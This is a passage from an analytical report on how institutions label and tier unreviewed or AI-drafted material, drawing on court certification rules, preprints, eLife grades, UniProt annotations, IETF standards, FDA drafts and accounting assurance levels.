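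The stigma objection seems weaker for police reports than for published articles. Testing an officer's account is part of a defence lawyer's job, and a retained draft can help a careful officer by showing the mistakes they corrected. The draft also does not count as the officer's statement, so it should be harder to present a correction as a change of story. The cost objection also looks modest. Legislative staff thought the total across about 600 agencies could exceed $150,000, or about $250 each if it stayed near that figure.

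One compromise is to drop the visible notice after review but keep the draft and the audit trail. That could work for a city's web page, and the EU's Code already lets signatories record the nature of a review and the AI's part in a text. It would work badly for police reports, because a defence lawyer who does not know that AI was involved has no reason to ask for the draft. The public defenders complained that agencies had kept their use of Draft One largely secret.

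### Courts and certificates for filings

American courts have also debated this for lawyers' filings, after some lawyers submitted briefs citing cases that AI had invented. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring everyone appearing before him to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft any filing or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

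Lawyers filed the certificate when they joined a case, so it was a promise about future checking, not a record of completed checks. Starr's template also put both alternatives in one sentence, so a signed copy did not show whether the lawyer used AI.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar rule for individual briefs in November 2023. Lawyers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. Opponents argued that existing rules already held lawyers responsible for false citations and that a special certificate could discourage the use of helpful tools. The court decided against the rule in June 2024. It gave little explanation but reminded lawyers that they were responsible for the accuracy of their filings and that using AI would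 not excuse errors.

The Illinois Supreme Court took a similar view in a policy that began in January 2025. Under the policy, courts should not require lawyers to disclose AI use in their pleadings, and the ordinary rules of professional conduct apply in full. By contrast, a local rule in Starr's district court requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page.

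The argument from existing duties is fairly strong for legal briefs, because an opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and a judge can punish whoever signed the brief. It is weaker for a police report or a clinical note, which may describe a conversation that later readers cannot check. These rules apply to people who file documents and not to judges, even though in 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI.

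## What do preprints and unreviewed database entries show?

Biologists have published unreviewed material under explicit labels for years, in quantities that few hospitals or courts handle. They post papers online as preprints, before outside experts review them for a journal. They also rely on UniProt, a protein database in which computers annotate most records and experts review a small fraction. Researchers have measured, for both systems, how often people keep the label when they pass the material on and how many errors the labeled material contains.

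### What the preprint notice covers

Screeners at bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, reject plagiarised, offensive or non-scientific papers and anything that could endanger public health. medRxiv also checks for ethics approval, registration of clinical trials and declarations of competing interests. In 2020 bioRxiv stopped accepting papers that proposed COVID-19 treatments based only on computer predictions. Like an "AI Draft" page on the EARS site, a preprint has therefore had some checking, but the screening doesn't test whether the paper's conclusions are right, which is what most readers care about.

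Many servers explain this in a notice. According to *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints*, the notice usually states that peer reviewers have not yet "certified" the work. medRxiv adds that preprints should not guide clinical practice and that news media should not report them as established. Both servers also print a short form of the notice on the PDF, so a downloaded copy keeps it.

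A preprint's label does not carry over to news stories, so journalists have to state that the work is unreviewed. Some omitted this even before the pandemic. In 2016 a bioRxiv preprint linked mobile phone radiation to cancer in rats, and several outlets reported it without mentioning that it was a preprint.

*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (Alice Fleerackers and colleagues, 2022) examined how online outlets covered COVID-19 preprints in the first months of the pandemic. Only about half of the stories gave any sign of uncertainty, such as calling the study a preprint, unreviewed, preliminary or in need of verification. Most stories linked to the preprint, where readers could find its review-status notice, but the outlets were much more likely to call the work simply "research".

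This may have done less harm than it seems, because journalists covering the pandemic did not necessarily rely mainly on preprints. *Making science public*, a review of how journalists use openly available research, describes one small study that found no significant difference in media coverage between medRxiv preprints and peer-reviewed papers on COVID-19 therapies. Journalists in several countries also reported relying mostly on reviewed papers and interviews.

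### How much did the missing review matter?

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020 with their journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2 percent of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2 percent of the others. Most of these changes did not alter the substance of the conclusions.

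*A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* cites several studies of this kind and concludes that there is no evidence to consider preprints less trustworthy than journal articles. The studies don't support a conclusion that broad, because they can include only preprints that reached a journal, and the pandemic sample includes only those that did so quickly. About 80 percent of preprints on the two servers are eventually published in journals, after an average of 250 days, according to an annual review of the journal eLife by Rodgers and Pattinson. The weakest papers are probably over-represented among the rest. An unchanged conclusion can also be wrong, since a hurried reviewer can miss the same error as the author. The 17.2 percent figure measures how often conclusions changed between preprint and publication, not the error rate of preprints.

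### Do lay readers understand the word?

Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, ran five studies with non-scientists in Germany and the United States. Without an explanation of the difference, participants found results from preprints as credible as those from peer-reviewed articles. They rated preprints as less credible when the researchers explained peer review and said that preprints had not been through it. A shorter explanation also lowered the ratings, and the researchers recommended that authors add it to their preprints.

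An explanation inside a news story may help less. *Public understanding of preprints* analysed 1,702 definitions of "preprint" by American students and members of the public, and only about two in five matched what scholars mean by the term. Including a definition in the article improved the students' answers but not the general public's. The two results are compatible, because recognising that a study is less certain is easier than defining its status. Still, they make it hard to assume that adding one sentence will fix a confusing label.

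The word "preprint" is part of the problem. *Preprints in times of COVID19* points out that it implies the paper will be printed, and so is good enough to print. The article suggests "unrefereed manuscript" or "manuscript awaiting peer review" instead. "Unrefereed manuscript" is probably safer, since many preprints are not awaiting peer review.

Even a reader who fully understands the label does not know how much to discount the result. Wingen and colleagues showed that an explanation lowers trust, but neither the notice nor the explanation includes a figure for how often preprints turn out to be wrong.

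### eLife's graded assessments

Most journals either accept a paper, which then counts as peer reviewed, or reject it and usually keep the reviews private. In 2023 eLife, a large non-profit journal in the life sciences, stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. Its editors still choose which submissions to review, and they consider only papers already available as preprints. eLife publishes every paper it sends to reviewers, along with the reviews and a short assessment, whatever the reviewers thought. Authors can then revise the paper or declare it final.

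The eLife assessment grades the significance of the findings separately from the strength of the evidence, much as SLSA split its single set of levels into tracks. The significance can be "landmark", "fundamental", "important", "valuable" or "useful". The strength of the evidence, from highest to lowest, can be "exceptional", "compelling", "convincing", "solid", "incomplete" or "inadequate". eLife publishes a definition for each term. For example, "important" findings have implications beyond a single subfield, and "valuable" ones have implications for a subfield.

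Readers do not know these fixed definitions by heart. Hardwicke and colleagues (2024), whose experiment preLights featured, asked 301 people with graduate or doctoral degrees to rate hypothetical studies described in eLife's terms. Only 20 percent gave ratings that matched the intended order of the significance terms, and 15 percent did so for the strength-of-evidence terms. With plainer terms that the researchers had devised, the figures rose to 62 and 67 percent. eLife's scale is easy to misread because "useful", the lowest significance grade, sounds like praise when it appears alone. This seems fairly easy to fix, for instance by printing the whole scale beside the chosen term.

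The grades apply to one version of a paper, and eLife can change them when the authors revise it. In *The eLife Model*, Adamson analyzed more than 2,000 articles and confirmed that authors are willing to respond to the reviews. A public grade may give them a reason to revise, although authors at ordinary journals also revise, because they have to.

eLife paid for the change with its standing. Clarivate, the company that runs the Web of Science index and calculates journals' impact factors, announced in late 2024 that eLife would lose its impact factor. This number is an average of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and many universities use it to judge the people who publish there. Clarivate objected to a journal publishing papers regardless of what peer review had found. Web of Science would index only those eLife papers whose evidence reviewers had rated "solid" or better.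 A downstream user thus turned the six grades back into pass and fail.

| | Feb–Dec 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 5,590 | 6,396 | 2,853 |
| Sent for peer review | 1,513 | 1,719 | 1,013 |
| Share sent for review | 27% | 27% | 35% |

These figures from Rodgers and Pattinson suggest that authors minded losing the impact factor far more than they minded the public grades. Monthly submissions rose slightly, from about 510 in the first year of the new model to about 530 in the second, then fell to about 240 in 2025. Submissions fell by 18 percent in the UK and 80 percent in China, and eLife attributes such differences to how heavily each country relies on impact factors to assess researchers.

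The quality of eLife's papers seems to have held steady. *Scientific Publishing*, a 2026 eLife editorial, compared the terms reviewers chose to grade papers in the last year of the old model with those they chose before and after Clarivate's decision, and found the distributions "remarkably similar". Rodgers and Pattinson also take the rising share of papers sent for review as a sign that weaker submissions fell the most. The steady grades count against another explanation, that editors became less selective because they had fewer papers to choose from. The grades are not conclusive, since reviewers may grade against what they are used to seeing, and both accounts come from people who run the journal.

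A reader still cannot learn much from a missing assessment. The paper may never have been submitted to eLife, or eLife's editors may have declined to review it, as they did with about two-thirds of submissions in 2025. In the editorial, eLife concedes that it should have explained sooner how and why it selects papers for review.

### Preprint servers and AI-written papers

Screening has become harder since AI made papers easy to write. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, now risk a year's suspension. Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. This would include references to papers that do not exist and model output addressed to the author that the author forgot to delete.

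The policy allows AI drafts and, instead of relying on a label, holds every author responsible for every error in the paper, no matter what produced it. The server normally posts papers before peer review, but authors suspended for not checking their work must get work into a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return, according to TechSpot.

The evidence that moderators look for is good proof that nobody read a paper closely, but its absence proves little, because an author can run a script to confirm that every reference exists without reading the argument. The volume of such papers is another problem. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. They estimated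 that thousands of manuscripts with such references would reach arXiv each year. The research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson welcomed the attempt at deterrence but doubted that bans could work on that scale.

### UniProt's two tiers

The protein database UniProt had to handle drafts that were easier to produce than to check long before hospitals did. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a machine can read their order from an organism's DNA quickly and cheaply. Finding out what the protein does takes experiments, which biologists will never run on most proteins. Computers therefore write most of the annotations, such as a protein's name, its function and, if it is an enzyme, the reaction it speeds up.

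The database has two sections, Swiss-Prot for "reviewed" records and TrEMBL for "unreviewed" records, which computers annotate. *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases* lists the set steps for review. Curators, the experts who maintain the records, merge duplicate records and resolve discrepancies in the sequence. They check computer predictions, read the relevant papers in full, compare the protein with related proteins and link each piece of curated information to its source. The record gets a final quality check before it enters Swiss-Prot.

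In January 2026, UniProt had 574,627 reviewed records and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, or about 350 unreviewed records per reviewed record (UniProt, 2026). The ratio was about 400 in October 2022 (UniProt, 2022). It fell mainly because the unreviewed section shrank by 27 million records. Curators added a net total of only about 6,000 reviewed records in those three years.

The unreviewed section shrank because UniProt decided to keep fewer drafts. It was accumulating near-identical proteins from organisms that scientists had sequenced repeatedly. UniProt (2025) announced that it would restrict unreviewed records largely to "reference proteomes", each the full set of proteins from one representative organism. An unreviewed record outside these sets can stay if it has valuable information attached, such as experimental evidence or a 3D structure. The excluded sequences remain available in a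 separate archive. A later UniProt notice scheduled the full change for after the first half of 2026, so the ratio has probably fallen further since January. The reviewed section had reached 576,073 records by November.

Swiss-Prot records labelled "reviewed" can contain computer predictions as well as experimental findings, as long as an expert has evaluated them, according to *UniProt*, the database's regular progress report (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024). The label therefore does not mean that anyone tested the protein. It also does not mean that an expert approved every later change. Annotations changed in 506,048 reviewed records between the last two releases of 2026 (UniProt, 2026). Curators cannot have reread all of those records, and most of the changes were presumably bulk updates.

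### Evidence codes

UniProt also marks individual statements with evidence codes, because a tier on a whole record would hide these differences. Each code stands for a defined kind of support, such as a published experiment, similarity to a known protein or an automatic rule. One record can contain a function that a laboratory confirmed and a location in the cell that software predicted, each with its own code.

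The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for protein functions that UniProt and many other databases use, has its own evidence codes. IDA ("Inferred from Direct Assay") means an experiment tested the function directly. IEA ("Inferred from Electronic Annotation") means software assigned the function and no curator checked the individual assignment. A scientist who wants only tested functions can filter for IDA.

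Codes like these record the scope field that HL7's origin tag leaves out, in a form a program can use. Older databases relied on words such as "predicted", "likely" and "hypothetical" in the protein's name. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, ignored those words when they measured errors, because no one had defined them and annotators used them inconsistently.

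### How often were the annotations wrong?

Schnoes and colleagues wanted to know how often databases assign the wrong specific function to an enzyme. They chose 37 enzyme families for which experiments had established the members' function and the amino acids it requires. These families belong to six superfamilies, groups whose members share an ancestor and some chemistry but can carry out different reactions. The researchers then collected 7,255 sequences that four public databases had assigned to the 37 functions.

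Each sequence had to pass four tests:

- It matched the general pattern of the superfamily.
- It matched the pattern of the specific family.
- It had the amino acids that the reaction requires.
- Its match to a hand-built statistical model of the family scored above a set threshold.

A sequence counted as misannotated if it failed any of the checks. In Swiss-Prot, the average error rate was at or near zero for four of the six superfamilies. In the three databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation (TrEMBL, GenBank NR and KEGG), the averages ranged from 3 percent to over 60 percent. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80 percent of the sequences in at least one database were misannotated.

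The tests appear sound. The researchers searched the literature for experiments that contradicted their verdicts and found only six among the 1,155 sequences they had judged to be wrong. Other scientists later characterised 27 of the proteins in the laboratory, and the method had classified 26 of them correctly.

Review explains only part of the gap between reviewed and unreviewed records. Swiss-Prot contains a disproportionate number of the best-studied proteins, which are easier to annotate correctly. The 37 families were also harder to annotate than average, because proteins with similar sequences within a superfamily can have different functions. The figures are therefore a poor guide to TrEMBL's overall error rate at the time, and a worse one to its error rate today.

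About 85 percent of the errors in NR, the only database the team analysed this way, were annotations more precise than the evidence supported. The evidence showed only which superfamily a protein belonged to, or that it resembled a certain family, but the annotation named an exact reaction. This is a familiar error in AI drafts too. A clinical note, for example, may turn "some kind of heart trouble" into a named disease. The researchers recommended stating a function only as precisely as the evidence allowed, and acknowledged that this would make many records less informative.

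### Has machine annotation improved?

Nives Škunca, Adrian Altenhoff and Christophe Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, tested automatic annotations without choosing a few families in advance. They tracked the electronic annotations in an old release of the database through later releases. They counted an annotation as confirmed if a new experiment supported it, and as rejected if an experiment contradicted it or the database had removed it.

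By this measure, electronic annotations had improved significantly over the years. Their reliability had come to rival that of curators' annotations based on evidence other than experiments, such as sequence similarity. A curator who infers a function from similarity uses much the same evidence as the software, so the human label adds less than it seems to. This matters for any scheme that ranks human judgement above machine output by default.

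The improvement is uneven. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes laboratory tests of 122 representative proteins from one enzyme class. The researchers inferred from these tests and from sequence comparisons that at least 78 percent of the class was possibly misannotated. They recommend their approach for poorly studied enzymes, where an automatic system has few good examples to copy.

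### How a copied error comes back as support

Suppose someone misnames a protein in a newly sequenced bacterium. Another team sequences a related species, searches the database for the closest match to one of its own proteins, finds the misnamed one and copies the name. A third team copies the name from the second team's record in the same way. A fourth then finds several similar proteins with the same name and takes the agreement as evidence, even though all the names come from one guess.

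Schnoes and colleagues found what looks like such a cluster. A bacterial protein in NR was named "mandelate racemase", but its sequence fitted a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven very similar proteins had the same wrong name. The records did not list the sources of the names, so the researchers could not prove that anyone had copied them, but when a protein was misnamed early on, similar proteins added later often had the same mistake. Almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 were misnamed, compared with about 40 percent of those submitted in 2005.

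Copying can also remove a qualification. Pfam, a database of protein parts, used "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" as the name of a structural region found in proteins with many different functions. Some annotators gave this name to whole proteins without mentioning Pfam, so the proteins appeared to perform both reactions, which no enzyme in that superfamily does.

Corrections spread much less readily than errors. The team rechecked a random sample of 111 misannotated NR records some time after downloading them, and the databases had corrected three. NR is partly an archive of what scientists submitted, so its staff generally cannot overwrite their annotations. Review can also miss errors. One soybean protein was listed with the wrong function in both NR and the reviewed database Swiss-Prot, although a published experiment had shown what it really did.

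UniProt's rule system handles copying better because the copy stays connected to its source. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *UniProt* that curators write rules combining the detailed annotations in reviewed records with information on protein families. A rule might assign a certain function to every bacterial protein in a given family. At each release, software tests every unreviewed record against every rule and adds or updates the annotations. By August 2022, this system and a second one that learns its own rules had annotated 121 million records, just over half of the unreviewed section.

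A mistake in a rule can spread to thousands of records in one release. But a curator who corrects the rule can repair those records at the next release, which is impossible when people have copied a name by hand. A hospital that reuses AI-drafted text could correct its copies in the same way if each one kept a link to the original passage, although somebody would still have to notice the error.

### Names written by a language model

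Since 2022 UniProt has also used ProtNLM, a language model developed by Google Research that generates a name for a protein from its amino acid sequence. UniProt uses it for proteins that its rules could not name and that would otherwise be called "Uncharacterized protein". By 2024, more than 28 million proteins had a name from ProtNLM, according to Bateman and colleagues.

These names appear in TrEMBL, so the records are already marked unreviewed. The data also identify which names came from the model, which lets UniProt offer a search that returns all of ProtNLM's predictions. When the names were introduced, however, users had to leave the record to find the model's confidence score. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), an interview with the Google researcher Andreea Gane, explains that the score was available in a separate programming notebook,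 along with the model's ten best guesses. Few people who read a name on a web page are likely to run code to check the score.

The accuracy of the model's names is hard to measure because a protein can have several correct names, and so little is known about many of these proteins that even an expert cannot tell whether the model is right. A UniProt curator quoted in EMBL-EBI's launch announcement, *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, judged the names "overall remarkably good". This judgment is useful because the curator checked the names, but it does not establish an error rate.

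ProtNLM could also bring back the problem of copied errors. Its developers trained it on names from both sections of UniProt, after removing or standardising the ones they considered unsuitable. If a wrong but plausible name remained, the model could learn it and give it to new proteins. A second notebook helps users check a predicted name by searching for it in the records of related proteins. If those records all inherited the name from one early mistake, the search would find many matches for a wrong name. The check is still useful because a name that appears in none of the related records deserves suspicion, but matches count as evidence only if the related proteins got their names independently.

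### What institutions could copy

UniProt's labels are more effective than the preprint notice, mainly because they are part of the data. A program can exclude unreviewed records or select only those with experimental evidence, without anyone reading a warning. Readers of news stories see the preprint notice only if each journalist repeats it, and about half of the early pandemic stories had nothing equivalent. HL7's Provenance record can similarly hold the review status of AI-drafted clinical notes, but using it is optional.

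A fixed meaning also matters, but publishing a definition is not enough, as eLife's scale showed. This is less of a problem for UniProt because most of its users are biologists who work with the database regularly. Patients and defendants may see a review label only once in their lives, so its wording has to make sense without a glossary.

Nearly all schemes lack an error rate for each tier. An institution could estimate one by having experts closely check a random sample of items from every tier, including those that already count as reviewed. The samples can be modest. If experts check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious errors, the institution can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1 percent. This follows from a standard rule of thumb that when no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked.

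A single error rate for each tier could still mislead. In the same unreviewed database, Schnoes and colleagues found no errors among the proteins named as fuconate dehydratases but errors in 90 percent of those named as mandelate racemases. A hospital might find that its unreviewed drafts are nearly always right about appointment times but often wrong about why a doctor stopped a drug. It would need to sample each kind of statement separately to know where its few reviewers should spend their time.

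## What do draft standards and levels of audit show?

UniProt has two tiers, and there is no fine for putting a record in the wrong one. The engineers who write the Internet's technical standards tried using more tiers, and documents were supposed to move up as people gained experience with them. American accountants use four tiers, and falsely claiming one can end an accountant's career.

### The Internet's standards ladder

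The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes specifications for how software must behave to work with other people's software. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), engineers first post a specification as an "Internet-Draft" for anyone to criticise. An Internet-Draft has no formal status, and vendors must not claim that their products comply with one. Under the 1996 rules, the IETF removed any draft from its public directory after six months without a change.

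A draft that the IETF's steering group approved could then climb three levels:

- A Proposed Standard had passed community review and seemed stable, but usually nobody had to have built anything from it. The rules advised against using it where a disruption would be serious.
- A Draft Standard had at least two independent implementations that worked together.
- An Internet Standard had a substantial record of successful use.

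The upper levels depended on use rather than further reading. Two teams that build programs from the same text have to settle every ambiguity in it, and if they settle one differently, their programs may not work together. A hospital could test an AI-drafted discharge checklist similarly, by having two wards follow it without conferring.

Bradner's rules also included a version of the lowest-tier rule. A document on how to apply a specification could not have a higher level than the specification itself.

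Few IETF documents advanced to a higher standards level. *IETF Problem Statement* (Davies, 2004) describes a "vicious circle" in which vendors put Proposed Standards straight into full use, as if they were finished. The steering group seems to have responded by demanding more before it approved a Proposed Standard, which left less reason to seek a higher level. The procedures also discouraged repairs, because a corrected standard could fall back to the bottom level even if the correction barely affected anyone.

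The steering group was supposed to review any specification that had stayed below the top level for two years, and then every year after that, but it did not. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) dropped the requirement and noted that the missing reviews had caused no visible harm. It also merged the top two levels, since widespread use would now be the test for any promotion. The merged level was named "Internet Standard", partly because people could confuse a "Draft Standard", which was a nearly final specification with working software behind it, with an "Internet-Draft", which might be one engineer's first attempt.

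Removing a level from the IETF's standards track did not get documents to advance. *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (Kolkman, Bradner and Turner, 2014) reported that most popular IETF protocols were still Proposed Standards, and therefore changed the definition to fit the practice. The IETF described a Proposed Standard as "immature" in 1996, but since 2014 has described it as good enough to deploy.

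Removing a warning that everyone ignored was more honest than keeping it, but it changed the meaning of a label already printed on many documents. A specification from 1997 and one from 2015 can both be Proposed Standards, although the later one probably had a much fuller review. Some documents also still carry the abolished label "Draft Standard", according to *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed replacement for the 1996 rules. A hospital that redefines "clinician-reviewed" would similarly leave readers unsure how much review a document had, unless each label records the definition that applied at the time.

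### A series name that sounds official

The IETF publishes its standards in a series called Request for Comments (RFC), which also contains experiments, background papers and obsolete specifications. Huitema, Postel and Crocker (1995) complained in *Not All RFCs are Standards* that many people believe publication as an RFC gives a document some recognition. Each RFC has its status on the first page, but people often cite only the number. Their own memo, for example, is informational, but "RFC 1796" looks like the name of a standard.

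They still defended the single series because it made documents easy to find and smaller series had tended to vanish from the network. They had also seen very little evidence of vendors deliberately passing off other RFCs as standards. Their remedy was to publicise each document's status better, with a separate "STD" number for full standards and a list on the web.

A list can also record status changes that a printed page misses. The RFC Editor's *status changes* table shows that RFC 20, which defines the ASCII character set, had the status "unknown" at publication and became an Internet Standard in 2015. Other RFCs have gone from Proposed Standard to "Historic", so an old copy can make a retired specification look current. An AI draft filed in a hospital's "Clinical guidelines" folder could also look more authoritative than it is, and a link from the page to its current status would help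 more than a printed badge.

### A draft that millions of browsers used

Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, adopted a new key exchange method before its standard was finished. Key exchange is how a browser and a website agree on a secret key for encrypting their traffic. The companies adopted the method early because an eavesdropper could record traffic now and decrypt it later, using a quantum computer large enough to break the older methods. The new method combined X25519, a conventional algorithm, with Kyber, which was designed to resist quantum computers. The risk was modest because X25519 would still give its usual protection if Kyber proved weak.

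The method's name was X25519Kyber768Draft00. *Align Kyber names with draft-tls-westerbaan-xyber768d00* (Benjamin, 2023) added "Draft00" to the name in Google's cryptography library in May 2023 to match the Internet-Draft that defined the method. Browsers and servers use a number instead of the name when they connect, and the number for this version was 0x6399.

The US standards agency NIST then finalized Kyber and renamed it ML-KEM. Google's *A new path for Kyber on the web* (2024) explained that the technical changes were minor but made the two versions incompatible. The two halves of the combined method also switched order, according to BoringSSL's *Implement X25519MLKEM768 for TLS*. The final version got a new number, 0x11EC, so that no server would process one version as the other.

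Separate numbers for the draft and final versions made the replacement fairly orderly. Cloudflare planned to support both for a while, so that browsers could switch without losing their protection against quantum computers. It could also measure which old versions people still used. *Planned changes to Cloudflare's post-quantum deployment* (Benjamin, 2024) quotes a message saying that Cloudflare found no uses of two other draft identifiers in a week of sampled traffic and decided to switch them off. Google chose to drop the draft version from Chrome as soon as it added the final one, partly because continued support might have entrenched an experimental method.

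The method was widely used despite being labeled a "draft". By September 2024, about 17 percent of human traffic to Cloudflare used it, according to the same message. Its Internet-Draft, *X25519Kyber768Draft00 hybrid post-quantum key agreement* (Westerbaan and Stebila, 2023), had expired that March. The expiry changed the document's entry on the IETF's website but did not affect software already running.

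People also left "Draft00" out of the name. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, used "X25519Kyber768" in the titles of two public notices, *Intent to Experiment* and *Intent to Ship*. Google's library kept the old name without "Draft00" as an alias, so programmers could keep writing code that never mentioned a draft.

Dropping "Draft" from the new name, X25519MLKEM768, reflected the status of the ML-KEM algorithm, not of the whole method. ML-KEM was final, but in December 2024 the instructions for using it in web connections were still in an Internet-Draft, *ECDHE-MLKEM* (Kwiatkowski, 2024). RFCs now cover the method, according to Red Sift's *post quantum key establishment ten years later*.

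Hospitals could also give drafts a separate number. If AI drafts had their own type and a prescribing system accepted only a "reviewed order", the system would reject a draft even if nobody noticed its label. Correcting copied text would be harder, because a paragraph pasted into a letter, like a protein name copied by hand, does not change when its source does.

### FDA drafts that firms treat as final

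The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on how it interprets its rules, for example on what evidence a company should collect in a drug trial. For important topics it normally publishes a draft, invites comments and later issues a final version. Each draft carries the words "Not for Implementation".

Companies have good reasons to follow FDA's draft guidance before it is final. Even final guidance is not legally binding, so finalizing a draft changes less than the labels suggest. A company designing a five-year trial needs to know now what FDA's reviewers will want, and a draft may be the best evidence it can get. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor who interviewed 135 people for a 2017 report on federal guidance, found that companies feel strong pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval to sell a product.

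In December 2011 the FDA published draft guidance on how companies should answer unsolicited questions about unapproved uses of their drugs and devices. Under the draft, a company that is asked in public, for example on social media, should give contact details for its medical staff and answer privately. The guidance was still a draft more than a decade later. Companies were legally free to ignore it, but few lawyers would have recommended doing so.

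Republican senators complained to FDA in 2014 that unfinished drafts were becoming its default policy. In 2015, FDA withdrew 47 drafts that it had published before 2014 and never finalised. That number shows that the problem went beyond a few documents, but it does not show what share of drafts stall or how many companies had followed the withdrawn ones.

FDA formally states that drafts are for comment only and that companies may always propose another approach. For drafts issued after October 2014, its medical-device centre aimed to act on 80 percent within three years of the end of the comment period and on the rest within five. Issuing a new draft or reopening comments counts as acting, so the centre could meet these targets without giving companies a final version.

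Unlike an Internet-Draft, which expires unless someone updates it, an FDA draft stays up until someone removes it. Automatic expiry would at least make the agency decide whether it still held the views in a draft. It might not change what companies do, because they would probably keep following an expired draft if FDA's reviewers seemed to agree with it.

### Four levels of checking in accountancy

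A small American company that wants a bank loan can hire an accountant to do one of four things with its accounts.

| Tier | Work required | Independence | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Draw up accounts from the company's figures, without verifying them | Not required | None |
| Compilation | Also read the accounts for obvious errors and attach a report | Not required, but the report must disclose its absence | None |
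| Review | Question managers and look for figures that don't make sense together | Required | Limited |
| Audit | Assess risks, test figures against documents and confirm some with outsiders, such as banks | Required | Reasonable |

Every page of prepared accounts normally carries the statement "no assurance is provided". Anyone may prepare accounts, but state laws generally allow only licensed accountants to issue the standard reports for the other tiers. Auditors of companies listed in the US must also register with a national regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

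An audit gives "reasonable" assurance, which is stronger than the assurance a review gives, though the name sounds modest. An auditor gives an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented in all important respects. A reviewer reports only that they are not aware of any important changes the accounts need. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the reviewer looked, so the review report also describes the work.

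These distinctions come partly from a legal dispute between a New York apartment cooperative and its accountants. The building's managing agent had been stealing from the cooperative, which paid the accountants $600 a year. The accountants argued that they had only written up the books, and they had stated in their covering letter that they had not independently verified anything. But their own worksheet listed missing invoices, which they had not mentioned to the residents. In 1971 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $237,000 against them. The profession issued its first standards for compilations and reviews in 1978.

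The case suggests that for AI drafts too, a label that disclaims any checking should not excuse someone who noticed an error and kept quiet.

Liability also varies by tier. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue the auditor over serious errors in the audited accounts without proving an intent to deceive. The auditor must then show that it investigated reasonably. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, exempts reports on reviewed interim accounts from this liability. Accountants therefore take on less legal risk when they promise less, and they would want that before offering a cheaper check.

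Falsely claiming the highest tier can ruin a firm. In May 2024 the SEC accused the audit firm BF Borgers of failing to follow audit standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as records of new audits. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC barred both from practising before it. These penalties came only after years of false reports, and investigators could prove the deception because auditors must keep working papers. The EU's exemption for reviewed AI text does not require such records.

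### Can users tell the levels apart?

The evidence is mixed. In a 1983 experiment, Johnson, Pany and White gave bank loan officers accounts with different levels of accountant involvement. The level affected how reliable the officers thought the accounts were but had no significant effect on their lending decisions. The officers seem to have understood the labels but not considered them important enough to change a loan.

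Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) tested assurance labels on sustainability reports, with business students as readers. Students had more confidence in a report with reasonable assurance when a leading accounting firm had provided the assurance. Readers may thus judge a check partly by who signed it. This is sensible if the name is good evidence of quality, but it makes the level of assurance less informative.

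Lenders seem to value audits. Michael Minnis (2011) found that private American companies with audited accounts paid less to borrow, and that lenders gave audited figures more weight when setting interest rates. However, companies that choose an audit may also be better run in other ways. The study also compared audited accounts with unaudited accounts in general, so it does not show that lenders distinguish an audit from a review. Patients would probably find such grades harder to tell apart than lenders would, because lenders read accounts as part of their job.

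### Choosing tiers, expiry rules and penalties

Accountancy has kept four tiers while the IETF struggled to use three, probably because a bank can require a company to buy an audit. Vendors could already sell products based on a Proposed Standard, so they had little to gain from moving it to a higher tier. A hospital should therefore decide what each tier allows before it decides how many to have. It might let staff search unreviewed drafts, let nurses use a dosing table that one pharmacist has checked, and require a second pharmacist's check before the figures go into the prescribing software. If two tiers allow the same uses, staff will have little reason to seek the higher one, and the hospital could merge them.

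Expiry should be automatic, since even the IETF's steering group skipped its scheduled reviews. It should also affect the systems that use a draft, or it will have as little effect as the Kyber document's expiry did. For a dosing table, the software could stop showing the figures on the ward until a pharmacist renewed the check. The file itself should be kept, because someone may later need to find out what a nurse read. A clinical note needs a different rule, since it describes a single visit and a doctor may need it years later.

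Penalties are hardest to set. If pharmacists were punished for every error in a table marked "doses checked", they would be safest checking the doses and leaving the table marked "unreviewed". The penalty should depend on whether the pharmacist did the work the label describes, much as an auditor who followed the standards has a defence after missing a clever fraud. This requires a record of the work, such as the source used for each dose, and someone to inspect it occasionally. The record takes time to make, so a hospital might require it only for the tiers on which patients' safety depends.

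## What happens when AI-written code is merged without human review?
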